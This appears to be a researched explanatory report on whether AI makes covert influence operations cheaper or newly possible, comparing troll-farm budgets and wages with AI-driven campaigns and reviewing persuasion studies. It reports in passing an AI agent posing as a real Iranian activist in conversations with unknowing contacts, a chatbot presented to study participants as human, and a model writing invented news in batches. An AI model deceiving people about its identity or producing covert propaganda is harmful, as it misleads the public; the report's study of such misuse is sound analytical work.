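# Does AI make manipulation cheaper or newly possible? AI-driven influence compared with campaigns run by people

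## What does it mean to say that AI makes manipulation cheaper but not newly possible?

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort to change what a target audience believes, does or talks about. Governments, parties and companies long relied on human labour to run such operations on social media. Russian troll farms, organisations that paid people to post under false identities, needed hundreds of employees with skills in languages, media and coordinated messaging, according to a post on a University at Buffalo website. By contrast, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a single operator in Bangladesh whose program used the company's AI model, Claude, to write invented news stories in batches.

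People describe what AI changes about manipulation in two ways. The cost claim is that AI does what people already did, for less money. *The Soviet Union spent billions infiltrating the West* (Washington Examiner, 2026), by a veteran of Soviet-legacy security services, argues that the Kremlin has no new strategy and "is simply automating an old one". The novelty claim is that AI allows things that people could not do. Jessica Brandt leaned toward this claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, after Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from a Russia-linked fake video about a Texas Senate candidate. Brandt argued that a chatbot's answer lends a lie more credibility than any social media post could.

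### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation is influence that works by deception or by getting round a person's judgement. Persuasion is the wider term and includes honest argument.

An influence campaign can deceive people about its source and purpose even when its content is true. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who promoted a supposed research institute whose website carried a good deal of real scholarship. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Readers could have learned true things from these articles, but the operators hid who ran the site and why.

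Most experiments on AI measure persuasion, so it matters whether their results carry over to covert persuasion. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. The chatbot introduced itself as an AI to some participants and as a human to others. Both versions moved opinion, and the difference between them was 0.00 points on a five-point scale straight afterwards and a negligible 0.018 points five weeks later. Open chatbots are therefore a fair guide to disguised ones, at least for a short typed exchange about policy, though the result may not extend to a false friendship kept up for months.

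### The 2023 forecast

Both claims appear in the best-known early forecast, *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023). The report came out of a workshop that researchers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory held with 30 experts in October 2021. It covers what would happen once propagandists could use language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Its headings are actors, behaviour and content, taken from a framework that disinformation researchers already used.

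Under actors, they expected cheaper propaganda to attract more propagandists of more kinds, and to favour hired firms that automate their writing. Under behaviour, they expected bigger campaigns, cheaper use of existing tactics such as trying a message on one platform before spreading it to others, and new tactics, above all chatbots that try to persuade people one at a time. Under content, they expected more convincing text from propagandists who know little of their target's language or culture. They also expected operations to become harder to detect, since investigators had often caught them by their copied-and-pasted posts and a model can word every post differently.

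Of these changes, only the arrival of new tactics is explicitly a claim that AI makes something new possible. Most of the others concern price or quality. The paper expressed high confidence that language models would be useful for influence operations but much less confidence about how, and it described many of the changes as "possibilities rather than inevitabilities".

Later assessments are mixed. *Cheap Tricks* (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025) reviewed known campaigns for Graphika, a firm that tracks online networks. It found that production was faster and larger, but the content was low in quality and reached few real users. DiResta, who co-wrote the forecast, returned to the subject in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). By then the case that AI improves quality looked stronger, but its effect on public opinion remained in question.

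### Three meanings of "newly possible"

Much of the argument between the two claims comes from the word "possible", which people use in three ways.

Strictly speaking, AI makes a form of manipulation newly possible only if people could not have done it at any price, however many were hired. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that a model could write an original article for each combination of reader demographics, which they called "infeasible for human writers". Six age bands, two sexes, fifty American states and four levels of education make 2,400 combinations, and 2,400 writers could produce an article for each in a day. That would be an absurd way to spend money, but it could be done, so the example is not newly possible by this standard.

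In a looser sense, "newly possible" also covers things that people could always have done but that were never worth the price. Suppose ten property developers each want a local council to change its mind, and each stands to gain $8,000. If a campaign costs $10,000, none of them will pay for one. Once the price falls by 30%, to $7,000, all ten may do so, even though nobody has invented a new technique.

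Finally, "cheaper" can mean that more groups can afford manipulation. Some campaigns were worth the money to many groups, but only states and rich firms had the money. The same University at Buffalo post describes influence operations as moving from well-funded bodies to "grassroots operatives". *Tailored Truths* (2025), a paper on persuasion by language models, similarly suggests that small political groups and commercial interests could now afford to try to influence council elections and district attorney races. The paper notes that turnout in council elections is only around 15%. Low turnout helps a campaign because few votes decide the result, but it also limits the campaign because most of the people it persuades won't vote.

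Under the two looser meanings, then, a lower price can change what happens. Even if AI only makes existing techniques cheaper, campaigns can appear in towns that never had one. But not every price cut has this effect. If the cost of a campaign falls from $1 million to $500,000, the ten developers still won't run one.

The kind of cost matters as well as its size. A fixed cost is what an operator must spend before sending the first message, and a marginal cost is what each additional message, account or conversation adds. A troll farm has to find premises and recruit and train staff before it posts anything, and then it pays wages, often low ones, for each hour of posting. A group that could afford those wages may still be unable to raise the money to start.

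The largest fixed cost of AI-driven influence is training the model, which the developer pays for rather than the campaign's operator. Goldstein and colleagues estimated that training a leading model in 2022 could cost at least tens of millions of dollars. An operator who rents access pays roughly the inference cost (the price of the computing a trained model needs to produce an output) plus the developer's margin. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they use it, the operator needs only suitable hardware and electricity.

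### Cost per changed mind

How far the price of a whole campaign falls depends on what else is on the bill. The cost per changed mind is total spending divided by the number of people whose view the campaign changed:

**cost per changed mind = (content + accounts + distribution + management) ÷ (people reached × change per person reached)**

Content is the writing, translation and images. Distribution here means the advertising, media outlets and paid influencers that put a message in front of real people. Fake accounts do this too, but they have their own prices and so get a separate term. Management covers planning and supervision, including the reviewer's time in a human-machine team, where a model drafts each text and a person checks it before it goes out. The change per person reached is an average, so if 1,000 people see a message and one changes their view, it is 0.1%.

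A hypothetical campaign has a budget of $100,000: $20,000 for content, $15,000 for accounts, $50,000 for distribution and $15,000 for management. It reaches a million people and changes the minds of 0.1% of them.

| Version of the campaign | Total spending | People reached | Change per person | Minds changed | Cost per changed mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write everything | $100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $100 |
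| Writing is free | $80,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | $80 |
| Writing is free and the saving goes on distribution | $100,000 | 1,400,000 | 0.1% | 1,400 | $71 |
| Writing costs the same but persuades twice as well | $100,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2,000 | $50 |

If writing is 20% of a campaign's budget, making the writing free cuts the total by at most 20%. In practice the saving is smaller, since somebody has to check the output.

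Getting past that ceiling takes more than cheaper text. An operator can put the saved $20,000 into advertising, which lowers the cost of a changed mind to $71 if spending on accounts and management doesn't have to grow and the extra advertising works as well as the first. Better text helps more than free text, because doubling the effect on each reader halves the cost of a changed mind. An AI agent, a system that carries out many steps by itself, might also open the accounts and do the posting, which would reduce the cost of accounts and management.

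Chen and colleagues did this calculation for online video advertising, using a price of $50 per thousand showings and a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points. That is one changed mind for every 2,000 showings, or $100 per changed mind. The price is much more certain than the effect. They assumed that an advertisement has 1% of the effect in the real world that it had in their survey, but the twelve experts they consulted gave estimates from 1% to 60%.

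Their chatbot trial illustrates how small the content term can be. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to the chatbot, and each conversation cost them $3.68, of which about five cents was for inference. Free inference would have saved them little more than 1%, although this calculation leaves out the researchers' work on the chatbot's instructions.

Some operators are not trying to change minds. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with two Clemson University researchers who had followed a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516. The campaign spread invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before one of these stories appeared, so counting posts on X that contained both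 names gave a clean measure of its spread. Across eleven stories, an average of about 8% of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after a story appeared was about that story.

An operator who wants that result is paying for discussion, perhaps hoping that politicians will mistake it for public opinion. Measuring the cost per changed mind would make such a campaign look like a waste of money even when it had worked, so it makes more sense to measure the cost against the share of the conversation it gained.

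### How far an operation spreads

Outsiders seldom know an operator's budget, and they can hardly ever count changed minds. What they can see is where the material travels. Ben Nimmo, a researcher of influence operations, built a measure on that in 2020, in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories:

- Category One: the material stays in one community on one platform.
- Category Two: it spreads in one community across several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
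- Category Three: it reaches several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: it leaves social media, and mainstream media repeat it.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

AI companies now use the scale when they report on operations they have shut down. OpenAI put the campaign around the supposed research institute at the lower end of Category Three. Its posts typically drew few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

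The scale roughly measures how many kinds of people an operation reached, but not how much it changed each of them. It suits operations that need a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it fits badly when wide exposure was never the aim, as when an operator builds relationships with a few people. Anthropic described an operation of roughly that kind, in which an AI agent posed as a real Iranian activist and held political conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The company rated it Category Two, which reasonably describes how far the material spread but not how the conversations affected the people in them.

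## What did manipulation campaigns run by people cost?

Troll farms do not publish their accounts, but outsiders know roughly what they cost because hackers leaked files, prosecutors filed charges and workers talked to reporters. Some of the figures come from an accountant's own records and others from a single job offer, so their quality varies widely.

### Russia's Internet Research Agency

The best-documented troll farm is the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company financed by Yevgeny Prigozhin, a restaurateur with Russian government contracts. BuzzFeed's *Documents Show How Russia’s Troll Army Hit America* reports, based on emails that a Russian hacker group leaked in 2014, that the agency employed more than 600 people and was on course to spend over $10 million that year, half of it in cash. The $10 million is a projection from about five months of spending. The emails are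 also in some doubt, and Igor Osadchy, apparently the head of the agency's English-language project, called them a provocation, although nobody had shown any of the group's leaks to be false.

Hundreds of the agency's workers commented on Russian-language blogs. Its English-language project began in April 2014 with 25 employees and cost over $75,000 in its first month. That is about $3,000 per employee, including wages and expenses, which is roughly twice the agency's average. Start-up costs may explain part of the difference, but writing for foreigners was probably more expensive from the beginning.

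Managers expected each worker to post 50 comments a day under news articles. On Facebook, a worker was to run six accounts, publish at least three posts a day and gain 500 subscribers within a month. On Twitter, the target was ten accounts and 50 tweets a day. These figures come from instructions, so actual output may have differed. Global Voices (2015) reported that employees worked from prepared talking points and placed their pro-Kremlin posts between posts about photography, fashion and sport. The agency also had to pay for these harmless posts, which served as camouflage.

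The common claim that these workers earned a few dollars an hour rests on estimates by Musser (2023) in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. Musser converted the 40,000 rubles a month offered in the agency's job advertisements to $2.86 to $9.53 an hour in 2022 dollars. The range is wide because the ruble collapsed in late 2014 and nobody knew the exact hours. The low end assumes 240 hours a month at the ruble's weakest, and the high end assumes 160 hours at its strongest. Musser also divided the cash half of the $10 million budget among 600 people, assuming it all went on wages, and got $3.62 to $5.44 an hour, although this average includes managers. The two estimates agree reasonably well, but neither is based on pay records.

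The agency's working hours and headcount are also uncertain. According to a summary by Wallace House, a journalism centre at the University of Michigan, Adrian Chen's 2015 article in The New York Times Magazine put the staff at 400 and the shifts at 12 hours.

RBC, a Russian business news outlet, investigated the agency in 2017, and two English-language summaries of its findings disagree about what a sum of about $1 million covered. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin troll factory methods and figures revealed* (2024) reports that the agency's American department received about $1 million a year and had 80 to 90 employees at its height in 2016 and about 50 afterwards. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) reports that salaries for the whole agency came to almost the same sum, and that another $200,000 went to advertisements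 and to hiring activists in the United States.

The Moscow Times' version fits the known wages better. A budget of $1 million a year is about $900 to $1,700 a month each for 50 to 90 people, but about $140 each for 600. A 2015 advertisement for the department's night shift offered $700 to $870 a month.

US prosecutors have much firmer numbers. In their indictment of February 2018, which the BBC's *Russia-Trump inquiry* reproduces, they alleged that the agency's monthly budget for "Project Lakhta" had passed 73 million rubles, or $1.25 million, by September 2016. That budget covered the entire operation, which also targeted Russia's own population, the European Union and Ukraine, so only part of it went to interfering in that year's American election.

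The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against Elena Khusyaynova, the project's chief accountant, is better evidence still, because it covers money already spent. An FBI agent who had reviewed her financial records put spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. These are allegations, but they rest on figures that she prepared for the project's funders. The figures also show that an annual estimate based on a single month can be misleading. Twelve months at the September 2016 budget would have come to 876 million rubles, about a fifth more than the 720 million that the project spent that year.

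If RBC's estimate is about right, roughly a tenth of Project Lakhta's money went on the American department's wages, advertisements and activists. That figure leaves out the department's share of rent and computers, so the true proportion was higher.

Advertising was a minor expense. From January to June 2018, Khusyaynova's accounts included about $60,000 for advertisements on Facebook and $6,000 for Instagram, while the whole project's proposed budget for those months exceeded $10 million. The rest had to cover salaries, travel, furniture, proxy servers and rubbish collection. The agency had the overheads of a medium-sized company, with departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimisation and finance.

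A later Russian operation offered less pay for more comments. In 2022 a reporter from Fontanka, a St Petersburg news outlet, applied for a job at Cyber Front Z, which appears to have had some connection with the Internet Research Agency. The offer was worth $1.41 to $2.78 an hour by Musser's conversion, with a quota of 200 comments a shift. That was four times the 2014 quota of 50 comments a day, but commenting on other people's posts is simpler than maintaining several fake American personas. These figures come from a single job offer, so they may not match what workers were paid on average.

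### Government commenters in China

People who post for the Chinese government are widely known as the "50c party", from a rumour that they earn 5 jiao, or about $0.08, per comment. Musser took the rumour to mean about 50 American cents, which is about six times the rumoured amount. The rumour is probably wrong.

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) studies emails that an anonymous blogger leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people. Commenters had sent the office copies of their posts to claim credit for completed assignments. The researchers extracted 43,757 posts from 2013 and 2014 and traced 99.3% of them to more than 200 government agencies, including the tax bureau, the sports bureau and the district court. They found no evidence that commenters were paid 50 cents, or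 any other sum, per post, or that they received any extra pay at all. The researchers guess that posting was part of the job or helped in performance reviews.

About 80% of the leaked posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. In a random sample of 200 of the posts, none argued with the government's critics or taunted a foreign country, although journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had nearly all believed that these commenters argued with critics. The posts came in bursts, often when protest seemed likely. On the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, the district office circulated an email about the riots at 5:30 p.m. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development. The researchers infer that the purpose was to distract people rather than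 to win an argument.

Their best-known estimate, 448 million posts a year for all of China, is much less certain than the Zhanggong findings because they extrapolated it from one district with an unusual revolutionary history. They did check the content of posts in other counties and found a similar pattern.

At the rumoured rate, 448 million posts would cost about $36 million a year. But if no one pays by the post, the posts instead take up civil servants' working time, which would never appear in a propaganda budget. At Cyber Front Z's pace of 20 to 25 comments an hour, writing that many would take around 20 million hours, or the full working year of about 10,000 people. This estimate is rough because the pace comes from a different country and a different kind of post.

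### Paid and unpaid trolls in the Philippines

Some of the work in the Philippines was free in the same sense. *Politics and Profit in the Fake News Factory* (Ong and Cabañes, 2019) draws on more than three years of research among people who produced political disinformation there. In the arrangement the researchers encountered most often, a politician's chief of staff told the office's junior employees to run fake Facebook accounts on top of their normal duties, with no extra pay. If the politician already held office, public money mostly paid the employees' salaries.

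Commercial workers were paid, but not much. Twinmark Media Enterprises ran advertising-funded websites that drew visitors with sensational headlines. Its writers, usually recent graduates, earned about €229 a month, or around €1.40 an hour at 160 hours a month. Researchers and community managers earned as little as €106 a month. (Ong and Cabañes print this as 600 pesos, but by their own exchange rate it should be about 6,000.) The company may have taken in as much as €7 million over four years from Google and Facebook advertising. It started publishing political stories because they attracted more clicks, and only later sold its services to politicians. Hiring a business like this could cost a client less than the workers' wages, because advertisers were already paying for part of the work.

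A complete campaign cost much more than these wages suggest. Cabañes said in a 2019 talk, reported by the Philippine news site Rappler, that producers quoted roughly 30 million pesos for three months, or about €530,000. Much of it went to the "chief architects", professionals from advertising and public relations who designed the campaign. Below them were influencers with 50,000 to 2 million followers, who got around 30,000 pesos a month. Thirty of them for three months would have cost 2.7 million pesos, or 9% of the total. Below the influencers were people, many of them students, who pasted prepared messages into Facebook groups.

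All these figures come from interviews, and consultants describing an illegal or embarrassing business may overstate or understate the amounts. The exact amounts are less believable than the overall pattern, which is that clients paid mainly for strategy and for accounts that already had an audience, and relatively little for the people who typed the posts.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

The best US figures on bought opinion come from a public comment process. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking websites or charging more for faster access. It received more than 22 million comments, and the New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021),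 an Associated Press story.

An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. According to internal documents that the Attorney General obtained, the group wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal of net neutrality.

The 49 cents per comment was supposed to pay for recruiting real people, however. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) reports that the group hired six marketing companies to persuade people to comment by offering prizes such as gift cards, but the companies made up the consent instead. One of them copied about 1.4 million names and addresses from a stolen database, as BuzzFeed News reported in *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, and took another 100,000 or so from an earlier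 FCC proceeding. Copying a name presumably cost the company almost nothing, so most of the 49 cents was margin. Investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies that paid for the campaign knew directly of the fraud, but concluded that its organisers had ignored warning signs. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines, slightly more than the group had spent on the comments.

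On the other side of the dispute, a 19-year-old student in California submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Typing them at one a second would have taken 89 days without sleep, so software must have submitted most of them. The student nearly matched the number of comments produced by a $4.2 million campaign, several years before language models could write a passable comment.

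These figures are among the most reliable for any human-run campaign because the investigators could demand documents from the companies. But they are prices for submitting fake comments to the government. The campaigns didn't need anyone to read the comments, follow their authors or reply, so the same money would have bought far less on social media.

### Russia's Social Design Agency

Contractors in Moscow also misled their clients, or at least had strong reason to. The Social Design Agency, a private firm led by Ilya Gambashidze, works for the Kremlin and has run the Doppelgänger campaign since 2022. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) describes how the campaign used Meta's advertising system to spread propaganda across Europe. Much of what outsiders know about the firm comes from leaks. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) draws on more than 3,000 of the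 firm's documents.

Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a promotional video in the leaked files in which Gambashidze appears while captions advertise "300 media outlets" and "20 think tanks". According to Euromaidan Press, he also mentions in the video that French intelligence had exposed Doppelgänger. He seems to have used this exposure, which would be a failure for most covert operations, as advertising, probably aimed at Russian ministries and members of parliament. He also describes a team of 24 people who follow more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages each day, and if this is accurate, the firm employed that many people for monitoring alone.

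A client in this position struggles to judge what it has bought, because it cannot count changed minds and depends on numbers from a contractor that wants more work. The firm kept producing such accounts of itself. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* describes a 2025 internal report about the firm's effort to convince people that Ukraine's president had bought luxury property abroad. A planning file for 2026 also leaked, and a translation appears in *Projects 2026*, on Khodorkovsky's blog. Such files are good evidence of what the firm planned and told its superiors, but not of what it achieved. EDMO's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty* found that the firm's systematic preparation brought only limited success in Latvia.

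### The figures side by side

The table gives pay in the currency and period of the source. A dash means that there is no figure to compare.

| Campaign | People | Pay | Output | Money | Source and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency, 2014 | Over 600 | About $3.60–5.40 an hour | Quota of 50 news comments a day | Over $10 million a year | BuzzFeed, from leaked emails; pay is an estimate by Musser |
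| Its American department, 2015–17 | 80–90 at peak | $700–870 a month advertised | – | About $1 million a year | The Moscow Times, from reporters' estimates |
| Project Lakhta, 2016 and 2017 | Hundreds | – | – | $12 million and $12.2 million | US Department of Justice, from the accountant's records; solid |
| Cyber Front Z, 2022 | – | $1.41–2.78 an hour | Quota of 200 comments a shift | – | Musser, from one job offer |
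| Chinese government commenters, 2013–14 | Staff of over 200 agencies in one district | No extra pay found | 448 million posts a year nationally | – | King and colleagues; district findings solid, national total an estimate |
| Philippine political campaign, about 2019 | – | 30,000 pesos a month for influencers | – | 30 million pesos for three months | Rappler, from interviews |
| Twinmark, Philippines | – | €106–229 a month | – | Up to €7 million earned in four years | Ong and Cabañes, from interviews and press reports |
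| Net neutrality comments, 2017 | Six contractors | – | 8.5 million fake comments | $4.2 million | Arbel, from an official investigation; solid |
| Social Design Agency | 24 monitoring staff | – | Over 1,000 opinion leaders followed daily | – | Euromaidan Press, from the firm's own publicity |

The total budgets are small by the standards of governments and large companies. Project Lakhta's $12 million a year paid for operations in several countries at once. But a local pressure group could not afford even the Philippine price.

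### What low wages did not solve

Low-paid workers were often bad at the job, and their most obvious weakness was language. The Internet Research Agency tried to hire English teachers, yet most of the comments BuzzFeed saw were in "barely coherent English". One of the agency's sample posts began, "I think the whole world is realizing what will be with Ukraine". In 2015 the agency advertised for fluent English speakers with a talent for writing, but such people could find other work.

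The writers had to pass as locals as well as know the language. According to the indictment, the agency gave its staff lists of American holidays and scheduled shifts to suit American time zones. In June 2014 two employees visited nine American states over about three weeks to gather intelligence. Even so, the agency's staff apparently learned only in 2016, from a real Texan activist who was told they were Americans, to concentrate on "purple states", where either party can win. An internal analysis of American news sites also found that people who saw pro-Russian comments assumed the commenters were ideologues or had been paid.

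Supervision was another expense. A quota is easy to check, but it measures how much people post, not whether anyone believes them. In an earlier study of the Philippines, *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, Ong and Cabañes interviewed an influencer who managed others. She said that real fans of a candidate produced 30 to 50 posts a day, while people working only for the money produced five. A young woman whose boss had made her run a fake account got only 20 Facebook friends, while some of her colleagues got 500. The researchers suspected that she had sabotaged the account.

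Strategists tried to fix the problem by paying influencers according to likes and shares. This gave them a reason to work harder but also to damage their rivals, and stealing each other's accounts became common. Employers still preferred people to the software of the time. One strategist dismissed bots as stupid, obvious and unable to inspire engagement.

Every employee could also leak information. Russian reporters exposed the Internet Research Agency's managers, fake accounts and methods within weeks of its creation, according to GIJN, an association of investigative journalists. Novaya Gazeta, an independent newspaper, got inside a troll farm in 2013, and a reporter from Fontanka got inside one nine years later by applying for a job. An operation that needs hundreds of low-paid recruits cannot vet them all carefully. It also needs written instructions, budgets and progress reports, which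 hackers later published. Almost everything known about prices comes from operations that failed to keep their secrets, which may make human-run campaigns look clumsier than they were on average. A small, well-paid team with loyal staff would have been harder to catch and would not appear in the table.

People who have to post all day copy and paste to save time, but the repetition makes a network easy to recognise. In Latvia, 21 Facebook pages with names such as "Mary House" and "Sarah Coffee" shared the same English-language post supporting ice hockey players who had lost their licences for playing in Russia. Writing 21 different versions in good Latvian would have made the network harder to recognise, but it would have cost more.

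## If manipulation was already cheap, why would cheaper content matter?

Troll farms paid their writers a few dollars an hour, and one student submitted millions of fake comments with ordinary software. If manipulation was that cheap, making the content cheaper still may not matter much. The sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. False and misleading content was already plentiful and cheap before generative AI.
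2. What limits manipulators is people's attention, their trust and the number who want to hear the message.
3. AI mainly lowers the cost of making content, which was not what held manipulators back.
4. So AI will change little.

In *Misinformation reloaded*, the best-known early version of this argument, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that demand rather than supply limits how much misinformation people consume. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, added that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but not to distribute. They defended this view after the 2024 elections in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The argument has changed little since. Simon and Altay (2025) applied it to six fears about AI and elections in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, and *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that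 AI will mostly reinforce people's habits.

The sceptics think AI lowers the cost of producing content, which was already a small part of the cost per changed mind, but barely affects how many people a campaign reaches or how much it changes their views.

### The deepfakes of 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan went through all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a copy of his voice to read out typed messages. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

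A crude edit was often enough to mislead people. For example, someone cut the word "not" out of a speech by Rahul Gandhi, an Indian opposition leader, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory.

The most famous case was a robocall before the New Hampshire primary in which a fake Joe Biden asked people not to vote. The magician who made the audio said it took him 20 minutes and $1, according to PolitiFact. A human impersonator would have cost more, but the saving looks trivial next to the $6 million the Federal Communications Commission fined the perpetrator. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that legal and reputational risks shape how influencers and political consultants use AI. To limit those risks, many make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone rather than attack an opponent. Unlike the sceptics, the paper treats these risks, and whether the content suits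 its social setting, as more important limits than cost and distribution.

Simon and Altay collected counts of how common AI content was in and around the elections of 2024:

| What people counted | AI's share |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Content that fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh (deepfakes only) | 1.9% |
| Fact-checked misinformation on Meta's platforms during elections | Under 1% |
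| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Examples of US election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |

These figures probably undercount AI-written text. A fake video often contains visible mistakes, but a paragraph written by a model usually looks like any other, so fact-checkers who debunk it may never learn that a model wrote it. The WIRED database may also have missed many cases, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, covering a slightly longer period, had 133 cases.

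A more serious problem is that "a few hundred dollars" is the price of one fake. Ten thousand different fakes would cost $3 million at $300 each, but only $10,000 at the magician's price of $1. The 2024 cases are good evidence that a single convincing fake was already cheap, but they don't show that thousands of different ones were. The sceptics can answer that nobody has time to look at thousands of fakes, so the argument depends heavily on how much attention people have to give.

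### Attention, trust and willing audiences

Most people see very little misinformation. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite research showing that a small, very active group consumes most of it, although anyone could find it for free. This group differs from other people in wanting misinformation, often because its members distrust institutions or are strong partisans. People who dislike vaccines, for instance, are much more likely to visit websites that criticise them. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. These differences would be hard to explain if supply limited how much misinformation people consume.

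Better fakes may not help much either. Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content before the balance shifted towards misleading content. People also judge a video by who shares it. Simon and Altay point out that poor footage from an old phone has far more impact when shared by the BBC than a polished video shared by an ordinary user. AI can't easily give an unknown account the BBC's reputation, even if it makes the account's videos look better.

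This evidence is strong for false news that people seek out, but weaker for covert influence, which can reach people who never asked for it. Operators can also imitate someone people already trust instead of building trust themselves, as the robocall did with Biden's voice.

Simon and Altay concede that AI content could have more effect where few other messages circulate, and most of the research comes from rich democracies with many competing news outlets. Kapoor and Narayanan also say their analysis may fit best in close, polarised races where voters already have all the misinformation they want.

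### Exposure to the Internet Research Agency

The best test of a human-run influence operation is *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023). YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April 2016 and the eve of that year's presidential election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. With the users' consent, the researchers collected eight months of pre-election posts from every account the users followed, about 1.2 billion posts in all. They used Twitter's own lists to identify posts from Russian accounts, so they could check whether users with more of these posts in their feeds had changed their views more than others had.

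The researchers estimated that 32 million Americans had at least one of the campaign's posts in their feeds, but 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, and the median feed contained none. The average feed also contained 106 posts a day from national news media and 35 from politicians.

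If the aim was to win votes for Donald Trump, the posts also went to the wrong people. Strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents did. Most of the posts reached people through retweets by ordinary accounts they followed, so few people had gone looking for them.

Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's positions on eight policy issues, their view of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure moved the vote 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points against him to 0.78 points in his favour.

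Even the top of that range would have been a small effect. Only about a fifth of American adults used Twitter, so 0.78 points among them is roughly 0.16 points across the electorate, assuming they voted at the same rate as everyone else. Each voter who switches sides changes the gap between the candidates by two votes, so the gap would have moved by about a third of a point. Trump won Wisconsin, one of the states that decided the election, by 0.77 points, more than twice that.

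However, the researchers didn't assign the Russian posts at random and couldn't tell which ones people read. One percent of the sample is only about 15 people, most of them presumably Trump supporters already, so the study provides very little evidence about what heavy exposure would do to an undecided voter. It also leaves out Facebook, Instagram and the release of hacked emails. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had worked, a belief that damages trust in elections whether or not it is true.

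A null result for one campaign in 2016 also does not limit how effective later campaigns can be. A model would have fixed the agency's poor English, for example. But the campaign's bigger failure was reaching people who already agreed with it, and better writing alone would not have fixed that.

### Forty-nine experiments on campaigning

Legitimate campaigns have the same difficulty, despite having more money and no need to hide. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field studies with nine of their own. In most of them, a campaign contacted randomly chosen voters by mail, by phone or at the door, and the researchers compared their choices with those of voters who weren't contacted. The table shows the average effects in the earlier studies, in percentage points of support.

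| Type of contest and contact | Average effect | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured immediately | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Primary election | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measure | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

An effect of 0.13 points means that a campaign wins over about one voter in 800. Personal contact did little better. After the researchers added their own studies with the canvassing organisation Working America, the average effect of doorstep conversations and phone calls in the last two months was 0.58 points, and the range still included zero. Poor canvassing doesn't explain this result, since the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a Philadelphia mayoral primary.

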